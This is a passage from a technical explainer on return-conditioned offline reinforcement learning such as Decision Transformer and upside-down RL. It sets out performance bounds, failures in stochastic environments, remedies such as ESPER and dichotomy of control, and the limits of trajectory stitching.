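- Near-determinism: every action in every state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most ε. The starting state may be random.
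- Consistency: the target falls by exactly the reward received, so f(s) = r + f(s′). Subtracting each reward from the target, as Decision Transformer does, guarantees this.

Under these assumptions,

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where J(π_f) is the expected return of the learned policy with targets from f. The left side is the return the user asked for, minus the return the policy delivers on average. The theorem thus concerns whether the policy keeps to its target, and a low target can be met by a poor policy.

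The ratio ε/α matters most. It compares how often flukes occur with how often trajectories in the data reach the target. Suppose a fluke has probability 1 in 1,000. If a tenth of the trajectories reach the target, few of those successes can be due to that fluke. If only 1 in 1,000 reaches it, the successes could all be flukes, and the actions in them would be of little use. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which something can go wrong, and the other from the return lost when it does, which can be all of it.

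With H = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 0.12 points out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 12 points, which is more than the maximum return, so it guarantees nothing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that for some problems with random rewards, the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

The reason for the bound is easiest to see when ε = 0. The probability that the policy carries out a given sequence of actions is the product of the reweighted probabilities:

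β(a₁ | s₁) · P(f(s₁) | s₁, a₁) / P(f(s₁) | s₁) × β(a₂ | s₂) · P(f(s₂) | s₂, a₂) / P(f(s₂) | s₂) × …

In a deterministic environment, taking a₁ in s₁ always leads to the same s₂ with the same reward. Collecting f(s₁) after a₁ is then the same event as collecting f(s₂) from s₂, so the first numerator cancels the second denominator, and each later numerator cancels the next denominator in the same way. A sequence that returns exactly the target is left with its probability under the behaviour policy divided by P(f(s₁) | s₁), and any other sequence has probability 0. The policy therefore always achieves the target return, and it samples successful trajectories in the same proportions as the behaviour policy.

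When ε is above 0, the terms cancel only approximately. At each step, an unusual transition takes the robot off course with probability at most ε. Luck may also have raised the numerator by up to ε, which becomes ε/α after dividing by α. Over H steps, the probability of choosing a sequence that would miss the target even without bad luck is therefore at most Hε(1/α + 1), and a miss loses at most H points. Bad luck can also make a correct sequence miss the target, which adds at most εH² to the expected loss. Adding the two losses gives the bound in the theorem.

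Brandfonbrener and colleagues set the target to the return that the best policy would earn if every action had its usual outcome. The learned policy's expected return is then at most ε(1/α + 3)H² below the optimum, and this gap is zero in a fully deterministic environment. In such an environment, return conditioning finds an optimal policy if the target from each starting state is the highest achievable return and the behaviour policy has a nonzero chance of collecting it.

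Both conditions can be hard to meet. If some deliveries start at the junction, the right target is 9 there and 8 at the depot, so no single target works for the whole task. In the original log of two operators, α is 0 for a target of 8, and the best target with any coverage is 5. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, point out that coverage and consistency together limit the targets to returns that the behaviour policy can produce, so the guarantee can't go beyond that policy's best trajectory.

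The theorem also doesn't cover tasks with continuous rewards, such as the D4RL runners, because the probability of collecting any exact return is then usually 0. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) handle such rewards by using probability densities and letting rewards vary within a small margin. They study a transformer with two targets, one for the reward and one for a safety cost. Under further assumptions about the model, they show that the difference between target and actual return consists of a small bias, a random term proportional to H²/√n for n trajectories, and a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√n.

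An online agent can improve its coverage by collecting new trajectories and retraining, as in upside-down reinforcement learning. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that this loop converges to optimal policies in deterministic environments. If the environment is close enough to deterministic, the result is near-optimal in some special cases, such as when the deterministic version has only one optimal policy. The paper also covers a variant that mixes random actions into every new policy. The proofs assume finitely many states, exact learning and unlimited data.

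### With a finite dataset

A trained network only approximates the reweighted policy. The second theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues limits what this costs:

J(π_f) − J(π̂_f) ≤ (C/α) · H² · √(2L)

Here π_f is the ideal policy and π̂_f is the trained one. L is the average *KL divergence* between their action probabilities over the states and returns in the data. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The expected training loss is L plus a constant that doesn't depend on the trained policy.

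C measures *occupancy mismatch*, which is how much more often the ideal policy visits a state than the behaviour policy did. Suppose the courier's state includes the reward so far, which makes the junction after the short road a separate state. In the single operator's log, 40% of trips reach that state, while the ideal policy for a target of 8 always reaches it, so C = 1/0.4 = 2.5. A network can have a low average loss and still perform poorly in states that are rare in the log, and C limits how much that poor performance matters.

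The factor 1/α does the same for returns. Of the trips in that log, 24% returned 8, so the network's error for this target can be up to about four times its average error at the depot. The theorem now requires return coverage in every state, though the proof uses it only in states that the ideal policy visits. For the courier, C/α is 2.5/0.24, or about 10. The loss averages over all the returns in the data, but the test uses only a high one, which may help explain why Emmons and colleagues found networks with nearly equal held-out losses but different returns.

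For a dataset of size N, the bound becomes

J(π_f) − J(π̂_f) ≤ O( (C/α) · H² · ( √c · (log(|Π|/δ) / N)^(1/4) + √ε_approx ) )

|Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, which the proof assumes to be finite, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The constant c limits how far the log-probabilities of actions can differ, and ε_approx is the loss that remains even for the best policy in the model. The symbol O hides constant factors. To compare the trained policy with the optimum, one adds (ε/α)H² for randomness in the environment.

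The fourth root comes from taking a square root twice. The average loss on N samples differs from its true value by an amount of order 1/√N, so L can be that large. But the return depends on how often the trained policy picks a different action from the ideal one, and Pinsker's inequality limits this only by the square root of the KL divergence. With a divergence of 0.02, for example, the probability of an action can be off by up to 0.1. The final error is of order N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the more usual rate of N^(−1/2).

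This slow rate may come from a limitation of the analysis rather than from the method itself. Liu and colleagues suspect this is the case, and they get the same rate for their own variant. The 1/√n term that Wachi and colleagues derive also suggests it, although they assume a more regular model and their result holds only as the dataset becomes very large.

### What a value-based method needs instead

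Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare their guarantee with one that Tengyang Xie and colleagues proved in 2021 for a pessimistic value-based method, which guards against overestimated values:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ O( H² · √(C · log(|F||Π|/δ) / N) + H² · √(C(ε₁ + ε₂)) )

Here π* is the best policy and F is the set of value functions that the model can represent. C is now an upper bound on how much more often the best policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there than the behaviour policy did. The errors ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far F falls short of realizability and Bellman completeness.

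| | Return conditioning | Pessimistic value-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Nearly deterministic | May be random |
| Target | The best achievable return, known in advance | None |
| Data | Cover the states the policy visits and the target return in each | Cover the states and actions of the best policy |
| Model | Can approximate the reweighted policy | Realizability and Bellman completeness |
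| Error for dataset size N | N^(−1/4) | N^(−1/2), or N^(−1/5) for the practical version |

The N^(−1/2) rate holds for a version of the algorithm that no computer can run efficiently. Return conditioning has a slightly better rate than the practical version, but nobody has shown that either rate is the best possible. Both rates have the same H² factor.

The difference in coverage is larger. In the two operators' log, 40% of trips use the short road and 60% use the bridge, so C for the best policy is 2.5 and the value-based guarantee can apply. Return conditioning has no such guarantee because α is 0.

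*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates the advantage of state coverage with a problem that has one state and two actions. A little data from a random policy is enough to learn what both actions do, and therefore to evaluate any policy. But a 20-step episode has more than a million possible action sequences, and methods that reweight whole trajectories need exponentially more data as episodes get longer. Return coverage is also a condition on whole trajectories, and α can shrink exponentially with H even in a deterministic environment.

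Value-based methods can also need exponentially many trajectories when the log records only outcomes. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Xie (2026) considers tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, and data that record only overall success or failure. Any offline method may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories for a task of H steps, even with deterministic transitions and good coverage of states and actions. Xie also identifies conditions under which far fewer are enough.

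### Bellman completeness

Return conditioning places weaker requirements on the network than value-based methods do. The network only has to represent one policy, as in ordinary supervised learning, whereas a value-based method must refit its network to new labels in every round of backups.

*Realizability* means that the network can represent the correct Q-values. This ensures that it can fit the targets in the last round of backups, but not necessarily those in earlier rounds. *Bellman completeness* means that the network can represent the result of a Bellman backup on any function it can represent. In the courier's world, a network that starts with all values at zero has to fit the immediate rewards first, which are −4 and −1 at the depot and 9 and 4 at the junction. Only the next backup gives the correct values of 5 and 8 at the depot. If the network can't represent the immediate rewards,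 its errors carry over into that backup.

A larger network doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In supervised learning, adding functions to a model can't worsen its best possible fit. But here, the model must also be able to represent the Bellman backup of each added function. Realizability alone isn't enough to replace this requirement, because a learner may still need exponentially many samples on some problems.

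*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can separate the two approaches. It constructs a family of deterministic environments with two actions and 3u + 3 numbered states, where u sets the size. The best policy takes action 0 up to state u and action 1 from then on. For each action, the correct Q-value falls linearly as the state number rises, until it reaches zero, so a network with two hidden neurons can represent it. The rewards, however, zigzag between odd and even states.

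A Q-network that starts at zero has to fit this zigzag in its first backup. In a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each neuron adds only one bend to the output, so the Q-network needs at least (u − 2)/2 neurons. A return-conditioned policy needs 16 for any u. At u = 160 (483 states), the Q-network needs at least 79. The data include every action in every state, so neither unseen actions nor the penalties that control them cause the gap.

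Zhou and colleagues also trained both methods on ten of these environments, with u from 16 to 160. Return conditioning with 16 neurons reached the best possible return in all ten, while Q-learning never reached it at any of five network widths up to 4u. Before scaling, the best return is 4u + 2. Q-learning fell short by 1 point in 47 of the 50 settings, the same as a policy that always takes action 0, and by between 32.5 and 126 points in the other three. A width of 4u is more than eight times the theoretical minimum, so these runs don't establish that a lack of neurons caused the failures.

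The conditions also favoured return conditioning, because three quarters of the trajectories came from the optimal policy and Zhou and colleagues supplied the exact optimal return as the target. They acknowledge that the method's success depends on expert trajectories in the data.

In another test, a ball had to roll through a maze, and the dataset again contained optimal trajectories. Across five network widths, return conditioning averaged between 89.6 and 113 points, while conservative Q-learning averaged between 11.5 and 37.8. Zhou and colleagues attribute Q-learning's lower scores to the lack of Bellman completeness, but the test doesn't rule out other causes, such as poor tuning. Return conditioning also fell short of the theory's ideal case, since the best trajectory in its data returned 137.9.

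## What goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance?

When rewards or next states are random, a high return in the data may be due to luck rather than good choices. The guarantees for return conditioning then allow large losses. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that such losses occur, even with unlimited data, in two problems with one state, two actions and one step. In both, ε is the amount of randomness, set here to 0.1.

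### A safe action and a gamble

In the first problem, the safe action always returns 0.9. The gamble returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average return is 0.1. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time, so its average return is 0.5.

A user who wants the highest return in the data will ask for 1. Only the gamble has produced that return, so the learned policy always gambles and gets an average return of 0.1. This is 0.8 less than the safe action's return and 0.4 less than the behaviour policy's average.

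Less randomness makes the loss larger. With ε = 0.001, the safe action returns 0.999 and the gamble succeeds once in a thousand tries. The policy still gambles every time and gives up 0.998 in expected return. The environment is closer to deterministic, but return coverage α has shrunk in proportion to ε, so the ratio ε/α is still 2.

The user could avoid the loss by asking for a return of 0.9, which only the safe action gives. But the user would have to know that the returns of 1 came from luck, and can't tell this from a list of returns.

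### A problem that no target solves

In the second problem, the only possible returns are 0 and 1. The good action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the poor action with probability 0.1, but the behaviour policy takes the good action only one time in ten. On average, 100 episodes look like this:

| Action | Episodes | Return 1 | Return 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Poor | 90 | 9 | 81 |

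Of the 18 episodes that returned 1, half used the good action and half the poor one. A policy with a target of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, although always picking the good action would earn 0.9. With a target of 0, the policy earns only about 0.11, because just 1 of the 82 failures used the good action. No other return occurs in the data, and collecting more episodes would only reproduce the same proportions.

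This happens because a return-conditioned model learns how often each action came before a given return, whereas a good decision depends on the average return that follows each action. The reweighting formula multiplies the chance that an action leads to the return by how often the behaviour policy takes that action. Here the good action is nine times as likely to give a return of 1, but the behaviour policy takes it one ninth as often, so the two factors cancel. The resulting policy acts as if its actions caused returns that were due to luck. Selecting successful trajectories also excludes those in which the same actions turned out badly, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck*.

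*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes these failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the objective. In the first problem, success means a return of exactly 1, but the objective is a high average return. In the second problem, the average return is the probability of success, so the criterion matches the objective, and conditioning raises the average from the behaviour policy's 0.18 to 0.5.

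In one-step problems with matching criteria, conditioning changes the success rate from E[p] to E[p²] / E[p], where p is an action's success rate and E averages over the behaviour policy's choices. The gain is the variance of p divided by its mean, here 0.0576 / 0.18 = 0.32. Conditioning therefore never makes the policy worse in these problems, but it helps little when all actions have similar success rates. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* describes this weakness as excessive conservatism.

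### Conditioning on average returns

Paster and colleagues use a gambling problem in which even a sensible target fails. The data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always returns 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the episodes that returned 1 come from this gamble, so a policy with a target of 1 chooses it a third of the time and earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average.

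Paster and colleagues' remedy, *ESPER*, sorts trajectories into groups and replaces each trajectory's own return with the average return of its group. The groups must carry no information about chance, meaning that once the history and latest action are known, knowing the group must not help predict the next state. They prove that, with unlimited data and a policy that takes the whole history as input, return conditioning can reliably achieve a goal if and only if the goal meets this condition. A raw return usually doesn't meet it because it reveals chance outcomes, such as whether a gambler won.

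ESPER has three phases:

1. A network assigns each trajectory τ to a group I(τ). A second network predicts the action from the state and the group, and a third predicts the next state from the history, the action and the group. The first two networks minimise −β_act log p(aₜ | sₜ, I) + β_adv log p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ, I), where the two β values set the balance. This makes actions easier to predict and next states harder. Meanwhile, the third network trains to predict the next state as well as it can.
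2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A Decision Transformer trains as usual, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

The second term keeps the groups from separating winners from losers, and the first keeps ESPER from simply putting every trajectory into one group. If winning and losing count as different next states in the second problem above, ESPER can separate the good action from the poor one but not wins from losses. The training labels become 0.9 and 0.1, and a target of 0.9 selects the good action.

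Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling problem and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half the data come from a nearly optimal player and half from a player that uses only that column and relies on that mistake. In a shortened version of the puzzle 2048, new tiles appear at random, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it builds a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average score over three training runs, where 1 is the maximum.

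| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer did no better on 2048 with 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them, so a shortage of data does not explain its result. In Connect Four, the gap between ordinary return conditioning and ESPER depends on the network. With a plain network instead of a transformer, ordinary return conditioning scored only 0.24, while ESPER still scored 0.99.

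ESPER's advantage over value-based learning is less certain. Conservative Q-learning also solved the gambling problem, as expected of a method that estimates average returns. It did worse than ESPER in the two games, but Paster and colleagues ran it with a software library's default settings, while they tuned ESPER's main settings for each task.

On the nearly deterministic D4RL locomotion tasks, ESPER should behave like ordinary return conditioning, because there is little luck to remove. Its average score over nine datasets was 64, compared with 63 for Decision Transformer.

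A run took only about an hour on one graphics processor, but ESPER uses four networks in addition to the policy. One of them must predict the environment reasonably well, or the grouping may fail. Training networks against each other is also sensitive to the settings, and the same data allow many different groupings, so results can vary between runs.

Averages work less well as targets when an opponent can adapt. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that a high return in a game may only mean that the recorded opponent was weak. An earlier remedy, Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, conditions on the return the agent would get against the worst-case opponent. Its estimates of that return are accurate only if the game has no random transitions.

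### Removing luck from the label

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER accounts for random next states but not random rewards. ESPER also still reduces each group to its average return, so the policy will blend two groups with very different behavior if their averages are the same.

Their method, also called *dichotomy of control*, conditions on a label z instead. This is a list of numbers that a network computes from the next 20 steps of a trajectory. The label has to satisfy two constraints:

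MI(rₜ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI(sₜ₊₁; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

*Mutual information* (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The label z is allowed to carry information about what the agent will do, but not about how chance events will turn out. Earlier methods limited the total information in z, so a limit tight enough to exclude information about chance events also removed information about the actions.

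In practice, Yang and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty. An extra network f gives a score to each combination of an outcome (a reward and next state), a label, a history and an action. It trains to score the outcome that really followed above outcomes drawn at random from the data:

penalty = β Σₜ [ f(real outcome, z, …) − log E exp f(random outcome, z, …) ]

If z contains information about luck, f can use that information to raise this quantity. The network that produces z is trained to lower the quantity, which removes the information from z.

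At test time, one more network samples many plausible labels z for the starting state, and another estimates the average return V(z) for each. The program gives the policy the label with the highest estimate, so the user doesn't set a target return. Choosing by estimated value brings back an element of value-based learning, although V(z) comes from ordinary regression on observed returns, not from Bellman backups.

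Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's average return equals the predicted return V(z) if the constraints hold exactly, the data reflect the environment's true probabilities, and training is perfect. The theorem does not guarantee that any label leads to the best possible policy.

They also found an error in the first version of the ESPER theorem, which the courier example illustrates. Suppose the log contains all four routes equally often. Group A holds "long road, bridge" (return 5) and "short road, detour" (return 3), while group B holds "short road, bridge" (return 8) and "long road, detour" (return 0). A policy conditioned only on label A and its current location takes each road half the time, and then takes the bridge half the time. Half its trips therefore follow routes from group B, although nothing in this environment is random. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, which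 now requires a policy with memory of the whole trajectory, but they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

The guarantee of Yang and colleagues still holds in this example because it concerns only the average return, which is 4 both for group A and for the four routes together. But the best route, worth 8, is in a group that averages 4, so a poor grouping can hide good behaviour even when the predicted return is exact.

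Yang and colleagues tested their method in three settings:

- The second one-step problem, with ε between 0.1 and 0.5 and 1,000 samples. Ordinary return conditioning and filtered behaviour cloning chose between the actions at random, while dichotomy of control came close to the best possible return at every level. At ε = 0.1, that is 0.9 instead of 0.5.
- FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid and sometimes slides sideways. The data came from a trained agent whose actions were partly random. With 30% random actions, the new method and Decision Transformer performed similarly. With 70%, Decision Transformer did little better than behaviour cloning, while the new method still performed reasonably well.
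- Simulated robots with random disturbances to their actions, and AntMaze with random changes to the rewards. The new method generally beat Decision Transformer, with clearer gains on the harder robots, such as HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

These experiments don't include ESPER or a value-based method, so they don't show which remedy is better. Dichotomy of control is more complex than plain return conditioning because it needs networks to produce the label, compute the penalty, sample labels and estimate their values. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't combine the good parts of different trajectories.

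### Repeated training does not remove the error

In the second one-step problem, an online agent can correct the error by retraining on the new data it collects, as long as the command is always "1". The share of the good action rises from 10% to 50% after the first round, to 90% after the second and to almost 99% after the third.

Upside-down reinforcement learning, however, trains one policy on many commands at once. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that this can prevent it from reaching the best policy. "Episodic resets" means that every episode starts afresh with a new command. A command here names a goal g to reach in h steps, and a goal can be a return if the state includes the reward collected so far.

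Their example has two actions and two possible final states, 0 and 1. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability 0.6, and action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.6. Each episode lasts one step, and each state is the command in half of the episodes. The best policy takes the action whose number matches the command and succeeds 60% of the time.

Suppose training starts from this policy and collects 100 episodes. Of the 50 that take action 0, 30 end in state 0 and 20 in state 1. Of the 50 that take action 1, 30 end in state 1 and 20 in state 0. Hindsight relabelling then ignores the original commands and groups episodes by their final state. Of the 50 episodes that end in state 0, 30 use action 0 and 20 use action 1. Given the command "reach state 0", the new policy therefore takes action 0 only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The rate stays at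 52% in further rounds, however much data they use. "Diverge" in the title means that training moves away from the best policy, not that the numbers grow without limit.

The general proof starts by writing each round of training as

πₙ₊₁(a | s, h, g) = π̄ₙ(a | s, h) · P(g | s, h, a) / P(g | s, h)

where π̄ₙ is the previous policy averaged over the commands it received. This is the reweighting formula again, with π̄ₙ as the behaviour policy. Because π̄ₙ is the same for every goal, only the probabilities of reaching the goal can make the policy respond to the command.

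In the example, those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so they can change the odds between the actions by a factor of at most 1.5. For the new policy to choose action 0 with 99% probability when the goal is state 0, the averaged policy would already have to favour action 0 by 66 to 1. To choose action 1 equally reliably for the other goal, it would have to favour action 1 by 66 to 1, and it can't do both. The same contradiction arises wherever two goals one step away require different actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

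The proof assumes unlimited data and exact learning. It also leaves out the buffer of best episodes that Srivastava and colleagues used, so it doesn't directly describe their agent. Štrupl and colleagues note that practical versions have produced useful results in random environments, but leave open when to expect this. Schmidhuber originally intended this procedure for deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns in other environments.

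### When a little randomness is harmless

In their 2025 paper on convergence and stability, Štrupl and colleagues examine environments that are close to deterministic. After any fixed number of training rounds, the policy's success rate at carrying out commands is close to the best possible if the randomness is small enough. In the example above, a 99% chance of reaching the matching state gives a success rate of about 98%, where the best possible is 99%.

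If the number of rounds grows without limit, their proof needs one of three further conditions. The first two, mentioned earlier, are that there is only one optimal policy and that every new policy includes some random actions. The third is that episodes can start from every combination of state and command that matters for the result. Mixing in random actions is the easiest condition to meet, because it changes the algorithm rather than assuming something about the environment. Online Decision Transformer, a version of Decision Transformer that continues to learn from new experience, similarly encourages varied actions. Whether the result holds without any of these conditions is an open question.

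Training can be unstable when the environment is not deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues construct cases where a tiny change in the transition probabilities causes a large change in the success rate.

These results also measure how well a policy follows commands, not its average return. In the first one-step problem, gambling is the best way to follow the command "earn exactly 1", because the safe action never returns 1. A policy can therefore be optimal by this measure and still earn 0.1 on average when 0.9 was available.

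## Can it do better than the best trajectory in its data?

Even in a deterministic environment, return conditioning is not guaranteed to do better than the behaviour policy's best trajectory. In the two operators' log, that trajectory has a return of 5, while Bellman backups stitch together a route with a return of 8. Researchers disagree about whether return conditioning can find such routes, partly because they use "stitching" for different abilities.

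*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three abilities. The first is finding a good path that is rare in the data by recombining pieces of more common trajectories. This reduces the data needed, since a large enough log would contain the path anyway. The second is evaluating a policy that differs from the behaviour policy and improving it repeatedly. The third is connecting situations that never occur together in any trajectory, however much data the same policies produce. The courier's log requires the third ability, because neither operator ever takes the short road and then the bridge.

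### A reward that more data can't reach

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the problem in a deterministic environment with three states and two-step episodes. Two processes produced the data. One always starts in s₀, takes a random first action and never receives the reward, while the other always starts in s₁ and always receives it.

| Start | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
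| s₀ | a₁, which leads to s₂ | a₀ | 0 |
| s₀ | a₀, which does not lead to s₂ | No reward | 0 |
| s₁ | Move to s₂ | a₁ | 1 |

At test time, the agent starts in s₀. The best plan is to take a₁ twice, for a return of 1. No trajectory in the data does this, but the first row shows how to get from s₀ to s₂, and the last row shows what to do there.

A value-based method needs two backups. In s₂, action a₁ is worth 1 and a₀ is worth 0, so the state is worth 1. In s₀, action a₁ is then worth 0 + 1 = 1, while a₀ is worth 0. The agent takes a₁ twice and gets the reward.

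If the user asks a return-conditioned policy for a return of 1, the reweighting formula gives 0/0, because no trajectory from s₀ returned 1. The only target with any data is 0, which every trajectory from s₀ achieved, so each action keeps its probability of 0.5. If the agent takes a₁, it receives no reward, so the target at s₂ is still 0. The only trajectories that returned 0 from s₂ took a₀, so the agent takes a₀ too. The policy always returns 0, and more data from the same two processes would not change this.

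The user could raise the target to 1 on arrival in s₂, and the policy would then take a₁ there. This would improve only half the episodes, because the policy would still reach s₂ only half the time. It would also break the rule that the target falls by exactly the reward received, so the earlier guarantee would no longer apply.

Even that would not help a policy that conditions on earlier states. When a Decision Transformer reaches s₂, its context still contains s₀, and every trajectory in the data with that history continues with a₀. The history is a clue to which process generated the data. This clue may have helped on Atari, but here it leads the agent to imitate the process that never found the reward.

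These calculations describe an ideal learner, while a trained network might extrapolate to a return of 1 from s₀. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point mass, which is a simulated object that moves around a plane. A wall limited the routes to a goal region, and only that region gave a reward. They built two datasets:

- *Stitch-easy* has some trajectories that move upwards from the start and others that move from the left side to the goal. An agent that imitates the upward movement arrives where the data show the way to the goal.
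- *Stitch-hard* adds trajectories that go right from the start, and this becomes the most common direction there.

On stitch-easy, RvS, the plain network without memory, did almost as well as the value-based methods and better than filtered behaviour cloning. Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept following the upward trajectories to the top of the plane. On stitch-hard, RvS also failed and did no better than filtered behaviour cloning.

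Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the target return did not cause the success on stitch-easy. Given a target return that the data did not cover, the network followed the usual behaviour in that state, which happened to lead in a useful direction. A return-conditioned policy can therefore beat every trajectory that starts where it does, but only if the usual behaviour in the data leads to higher returns. Bellman backups make stitching possible, but TD3+BC, which uses them, also struggled on stitch-hard, probably because of unstable training and its penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

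### A target that needs billions of trajectories

The best trajectory can also be possible under the behaviour policy but so unlikely that no realistic dataset contains it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with four states. In s₁, action a₁ leads to s₂ and a₂ leads to s₃. In s₂, the agent earns 1 point each time it takes a₁, and can repeat this until the episode ends. In s₃, each a₁ earns half a point. If the agent takes a₂ in s₂ or s₃, it earns nothing more. The behaviour policy takes a₁ half the time in s₁ and s₃, but only 10% of the time in s₂.

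Suppose an episode has H = 20 steps. The first step earns nothing, which leaves 19. The best possible return is 19 through s₂ and 9.5 through s₃, so a₁ is the better first action.

Now suppose the user asks for 5 points. To earn them in s₂, the behaviour policy has to take a₁ five times in a row, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. In s₃, it has to take a₁ ten times in a row, but the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Most trajectories with a return of 5 therefore went through s₃, and the learned policy will nearly always start with a₂. The same is true of every whole-number target from 1 to 9.

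Only a target above 9.5 rules out s₃. The lowest such return is 10, and a trajectory returns 10 or more with probability

0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁻¹¹

This is one trajectory in 20 billion. The number of trajectories required grows in proportion to 10^(H/2), so 40 steps would require about 10 billion times as many. Copying the best trajectories doesn't avoid the problem, because a log of a million trajectories would contain about two with a return of 9 or more, and both would almost certainly begin with the wrong action.

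A value-based method needs far less data because it learns from single transitions. About 5% of trajectories take a₁ in s₁ and then again in s₂, so a log of 100 has about five examples of the better reward. If the method uses the fact that the environment works the same way at every step, it can apply these examples to the whole episode. Backing up the rewards from the end then gives values in s₁ of 19 for a₁ and 9.5 for a₂.

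With unlimited data, return conditioning would also solve the four-state problem, but not the three-state one. The four-state problem is arguably more serious in practice, though, because it requires only a behaviour policy that seldom makes the right choice several times in a row, not data from separate processes with different habits.

### The same movements with three rewards

Brandfonbrener and colleagues then tested whether trained networks have this difficulty when rewards are rare. They used the point mass again, with a goal region in the centre of the plane. The behaviour policy was a random walk that drifted towards the top right, and each dataset had 100 trajectories of 400 steps. They kept the movements the same and changed the reward function, which altered how often a high return occurred.

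| Reward function | Points per step | Result of return conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of fire | 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | No positive returns |
| Sparse | 1 in the goal region, 0 elsewhere | Poor, but less so |
| Dense | 1 in the goal region, falling gradually with distance from it | Good, but below IQL |

The ring covers a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal has usually spent more time in the ring and has a negative return. Few trajectories, if any, have a positive return for the network to learn from. With the sparse reward, every positive return comes from a trajectory that reached the goal, so the returns at least show where the goal is. With the dense reward, even trajectories that miss the goal get higher returns for coming closer, and the network can generalise from these mediocre returns to better ones.

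Poorly chosen targets probably don't explain the failures. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six targets for Decision Transformer, from 0 to 300, and three for RvS, and reported the best result for each method. But they designed the test to expose this weakness, so it doesn't show how often it appears with real datasets. TD3+BC also had trouble, because the random walks left parts of the plane unexplored and its training could become unstable.

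### Shortest paths from random walks

An experiment in the Decision Transformer paper seems to contradict this. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each on a graph of 20 nodes. The reward was −1 for every step until the walk reached a goal node, so the shortest path had the highest return. A transformer trained on these walks produced paths that were nearly as short as possible. Of these paths, 15.8% did not occur in any of the walks, so the model must have put them together from pieces. The rest matched a segment of some walk.

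The agent in this experiment did not follow the standard procedure, in which the user sets one target and the program subtracts each reward from it. The model also learned to predict returns, and it produced a new target at every node:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible return-to-go, based on the path so far.
2. The program multiplies the probability of a path of k steps by (11 − k)¹⁰, which strongly favours short paths. A path of 2 steps gets about 58 times the weight of a path of 5 steps, since (9/6)¹⁰ ≈ 58.
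3. The model predicts the next action for the resulting target.

The model's probabilities keep the target realistic, while the extra weight pushes it towards the highest return that seems possible from the current node.

Suppose the shortest recorded walk from node A to the goal takes 5 steps and passes through node B after the first step. Another recorded walk reaches the goal from B in one step. In the standard procedure, the target is −5 at A and −5 − (−1) = −4 at B, which corresponds to a route of four more steps. If the model can set a new target of −1 at B, it can go straight to the goal and complete the path from A in 2 steps instead of 5.

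Chen and colleagues used this procedure only in the graph experiment. The result therefore supports return conditioning with a new target at every step, but provides no evidence that the version they ran on D4RL and Atari can stitch trajectories together.

Liu and colleagues prove that asking for the highest return in the data at each state does at least as well as any target that follows the subtraction rule. But it can still lead to the wrong choice. In the two operators' log, the highest return at the depot is 5, so the courier takes the long road. At the junction, the highest return is 9 and the courier takes the bridge, for a total of 5. The new target comes too late to change the choice of road. Liu and colleagues show that looking ahead over more steps can prevent this mistake.

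The random walks also make the graph an easy test. A random walk can follow any path in the graph, so a large enough dataset would contain every shortest path, and the model has to find rare paths rather than connect situations that never occur together. And because a random walk's next step doesn't depend on how it reached the current node, remembering earlier nodes doesn't push the model toward a poor route.

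### Unseen combinations of states and goals

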